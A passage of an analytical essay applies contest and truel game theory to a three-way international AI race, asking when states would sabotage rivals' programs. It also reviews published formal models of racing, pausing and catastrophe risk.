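If a hit raises Y's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, it is worth at most a fifth of the difference between winning and losing. Lock-in makes that difference enormous. If the loser could still live well and catch up later, the same hit would be worth much less. Sports data fit the model. After Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls. The drawback of smaller prizes is that contestants also put less effort into their own work.

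Sabotage also becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls it a "small number" phenomenon. A contestant that damages one rival gains on that rival only, and the other rivals benefit without doing anything, whereas improving its own performance would help it against all of them.

Suppose all the contestants have the same chance of winning and one of them, the saboteur, removes a rival. With two contestants, the saboteur's chance rises from 50% to 100%. With three, it rises from 33% to 50%, and the bystander gains just as much. With four, the saboteur gains about 8 percentage points, and with ten, about 1. If the attack reduced the saboteur's chance by 10 points, it would be worth making when the saboteur has one or two rivals, but not three or more.

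When Y first hits X in the race, Y gains nine months on X, while Z gains 12 months on X and three on Y. Z would do badly to fire that shot itself. If Z hits X at the start, Y moves into first place, finishing in month 30, and Z's finish slips to month 51. Z loses three months to get three months closer to first place, while Y takes the lead without losing any time.

Adding contestants makes much less difference if the new ones are weak. Say the leader has a 60% chance of winning, the second power 35% and the third 5%. If the leader disappears and the other two split its chance in proportion to their own, the second power rises to 87.5% and the third to 12.5%, so the second power keeps nearly all the benefit of its attack. AI in 2026 looks more like this than like a contest among equals. A third power far behind China therefore probably wouldn't do much to restrain it, though one close behind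 might.

The effect also depends on what the saboteur hits. Harbring and Irlenbusch found in an experiment that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, but each act of sabotage hurt all the opponents, so no bystander benefited. An attack on TSMC would likewise slow almost everyone at once. Export controls are closer to a model by Amegashie, in which each player can make its rival's effort more expensive. In simulations of that model with many players, nobody sabotages.

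These models leave out a lot that matters between states. They generally assume that somebody always wins, so they can't represent a war or an AI disaster that everybody loses. Many also assume a single prize and players who care only about the average outcome, not the risk. As of 2015, economists had hardly studied repeated contests or defenses against sabotage, and most of their evidence came from laboratories and sports. Referees can expel players for fouls, but no authority can remove a great power from a contest.

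### Which truel results survive

The leader is still the natural target. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace this idea to Shubik's truel. Studies of contests have found the same pattern. In experiments with three contestants, whoever led before the final round suffered the most sabotage. At the judo world championships, higher-ranked fighters faced more of the penalized defensive moves that economists count as sabotage.

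Players in a race, however, aim at the leader for a different reason. In a truel, they shoot the best marksman partly to protect themselves, because a dead player can't fire. When hits only delay, an opponent who has been hit can still shoot just as well. Players target X because of its arrival date. A country with excellent hackers and no serious AI program would be a feared opponent in a truel, but in a race nobody would gain a place by delaying its program.

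Contestants don't always target the leader either. When there are several prizes and only one loser, they prefer to attack the weak to avoid finishing last. Hsueh's *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* likewise finds that multiple prizes can redirect sabotage toward weaker opponents. X is the obvious target as long as the powers think only first place counts.

Holding fire can still be beneficial, and to more players than in a truel. Z gains 15 months on both rivals by letting them fight. Y may hold fire because it expects retaliation. X may even want to hide its lead. In a contest model by Gürtler and Münster, players avoid working hard in the early rounds because whoever gets ahead becomes the target later. An AI power could similarly keep its best models secret, which would make it harder for the others to tell whether a truce was holding.

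The weakest player's surprisingly good odds depend on the details of the truel. In the one worked through earlier, the worst shot became the favorite by firing into the air. Here, Z gets closer by waiting, but it wins only if X and Y exchange shots a second time. Getting ahead by shooting would be hard, because Z would need nine unanswered hits, five on X and four on Y, to arrive first, and by then it would be due in month 75.

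Firing first also matters much less than in a duel between two perfect shots, where whoever fires first wins. If X strikes first and Y replies, they end up in months 39 and 45, the same as when Y strikes first. In a race, the first shot is decisive only if it prevents the reply or brings lock-in before the reply arrives.

Since nobody leaves, there is also no final duel, and the duel formulas no longer apply. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* mentions an earlier truel without elimination, by Toral and Amengual, in which players try to convert each other to their opinions and everyone stays active until they all agree. That truel changes what a hit does, but it doesn't model lost time.

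### Models of the AI race

Most formal models of the AI race have only two players, so they can't show what a bystander gains. In Tan's model, for example, two identical states decide whether to deploy AGI now or wait. The first to deploy wins a prize if the AI is safe, and both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Write V for the value of the prize, I for the cost of deploying, D for the cost of a catastrophe to each state and π for the chance that the AI is safe. Let S be the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. The payoffs are:

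- First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares coming first with coming second. Each state wants to be first if V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in it race to deploy even though they expect a net loss.

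Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 50, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and second place is worth nothing. The states deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, although they should wait until it is worth 13.75. If a catastrophe costs 100 instead, they should wait until the prize is worth 26.25, but they still deploy at 1.25.

The result depends on how bad it is to come second. If the second state gets 40% of the prize, the threshold for racing rises from 1.25 to 6.25, and if the two share equally, neither has any reason to hurry. Tan in effect assumes lock-in, meaning that a state that loses the race can't recover. If it could, the suicide region would shrink or disappear. The catastrophe term cancels only because Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. A state that could delay its rival would break that link, but the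 states in Tan's model have no way to delay each other.

Tan expects the main result to hold with more players, since the catastrophe still appears in everyone's payoff, but leaves the formal treatment for later. Tan may be right about the decision to deploy, but that doesn't settle who would sabotage whom.

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can attack each other. Both would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but in the one-shot version they end up sabotaging each other. The result resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking no matter what the other does. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and new AGI-based weapons, each of which makes the situation less stable. Only the growing risk of a shared disaster might create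 conditions for cooperation.

A third power could weaken Root's first result. When X and Y are alone, mutual sabotage only delays them and leaves their order unchanged. With Z in the race, each exchange also brings both of them 15 months closer to losing to Z. If they see this, they have a reason to stop after the first exchange, or not to start. Root's finding about repeated play is harder to reconcile with the race above, where the prospect of a reply discourages the first shot. Repetition can support restraint when players expect many more rounds, but a race that may end in lock-in gives each side a reason to cheat near the finish.

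*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is more hopeful. As Tan summarizes it, safe development can be a stable outcome for two players if the harm from losing control of AGI outweighs the advantage of getting it first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race begins, not during one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the winner's advantage from 0 (none) to 1 (winner-takes-all). Two states each choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less the states have to fear a catastrophe for both to prefer a pause. Sometimes the leader pauses while the state behind races, because the state behind sees a chance to overtake. The model ends at the first success, so it also leaves out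 recovery.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster rises as the leader gets further ahead of what is safe. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader chooses to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. For example, if safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, a leader three months' work past the safe level has to pause for six months, long enough for a rival six months behind to draw level.

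A leader would hardly do that if second place meant permanent defeat. Fudenberg and Koh's result therefore fits a world in which the follower can recover, though the firms in their model never attack each other. They think the result might also apply to the United States and China. They find that a pause is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

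*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is an exception to the two-player pattern. It extends an existing two-company game to larger groups. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and in each round a company chooses safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development always brings a higher payoff in that round, but every unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. A company can therefore knock itself out, but it can't attack its rivals.

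| Model | Players | What each can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Two states | Deploy or wait |
| Root | The United States and China | Cooperate or sabotage, with preemptive strikes in a later version |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Develop at any speed, or pause |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Two or more companies | Develop safely or unsafely |

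None of these models combines three players with attacks that wear off. A fuller model of the race would also need shots that can miss, attackers who can hide and delays that depend on timing. Its results would depend heavily on how long each kind of attack really delays a program.
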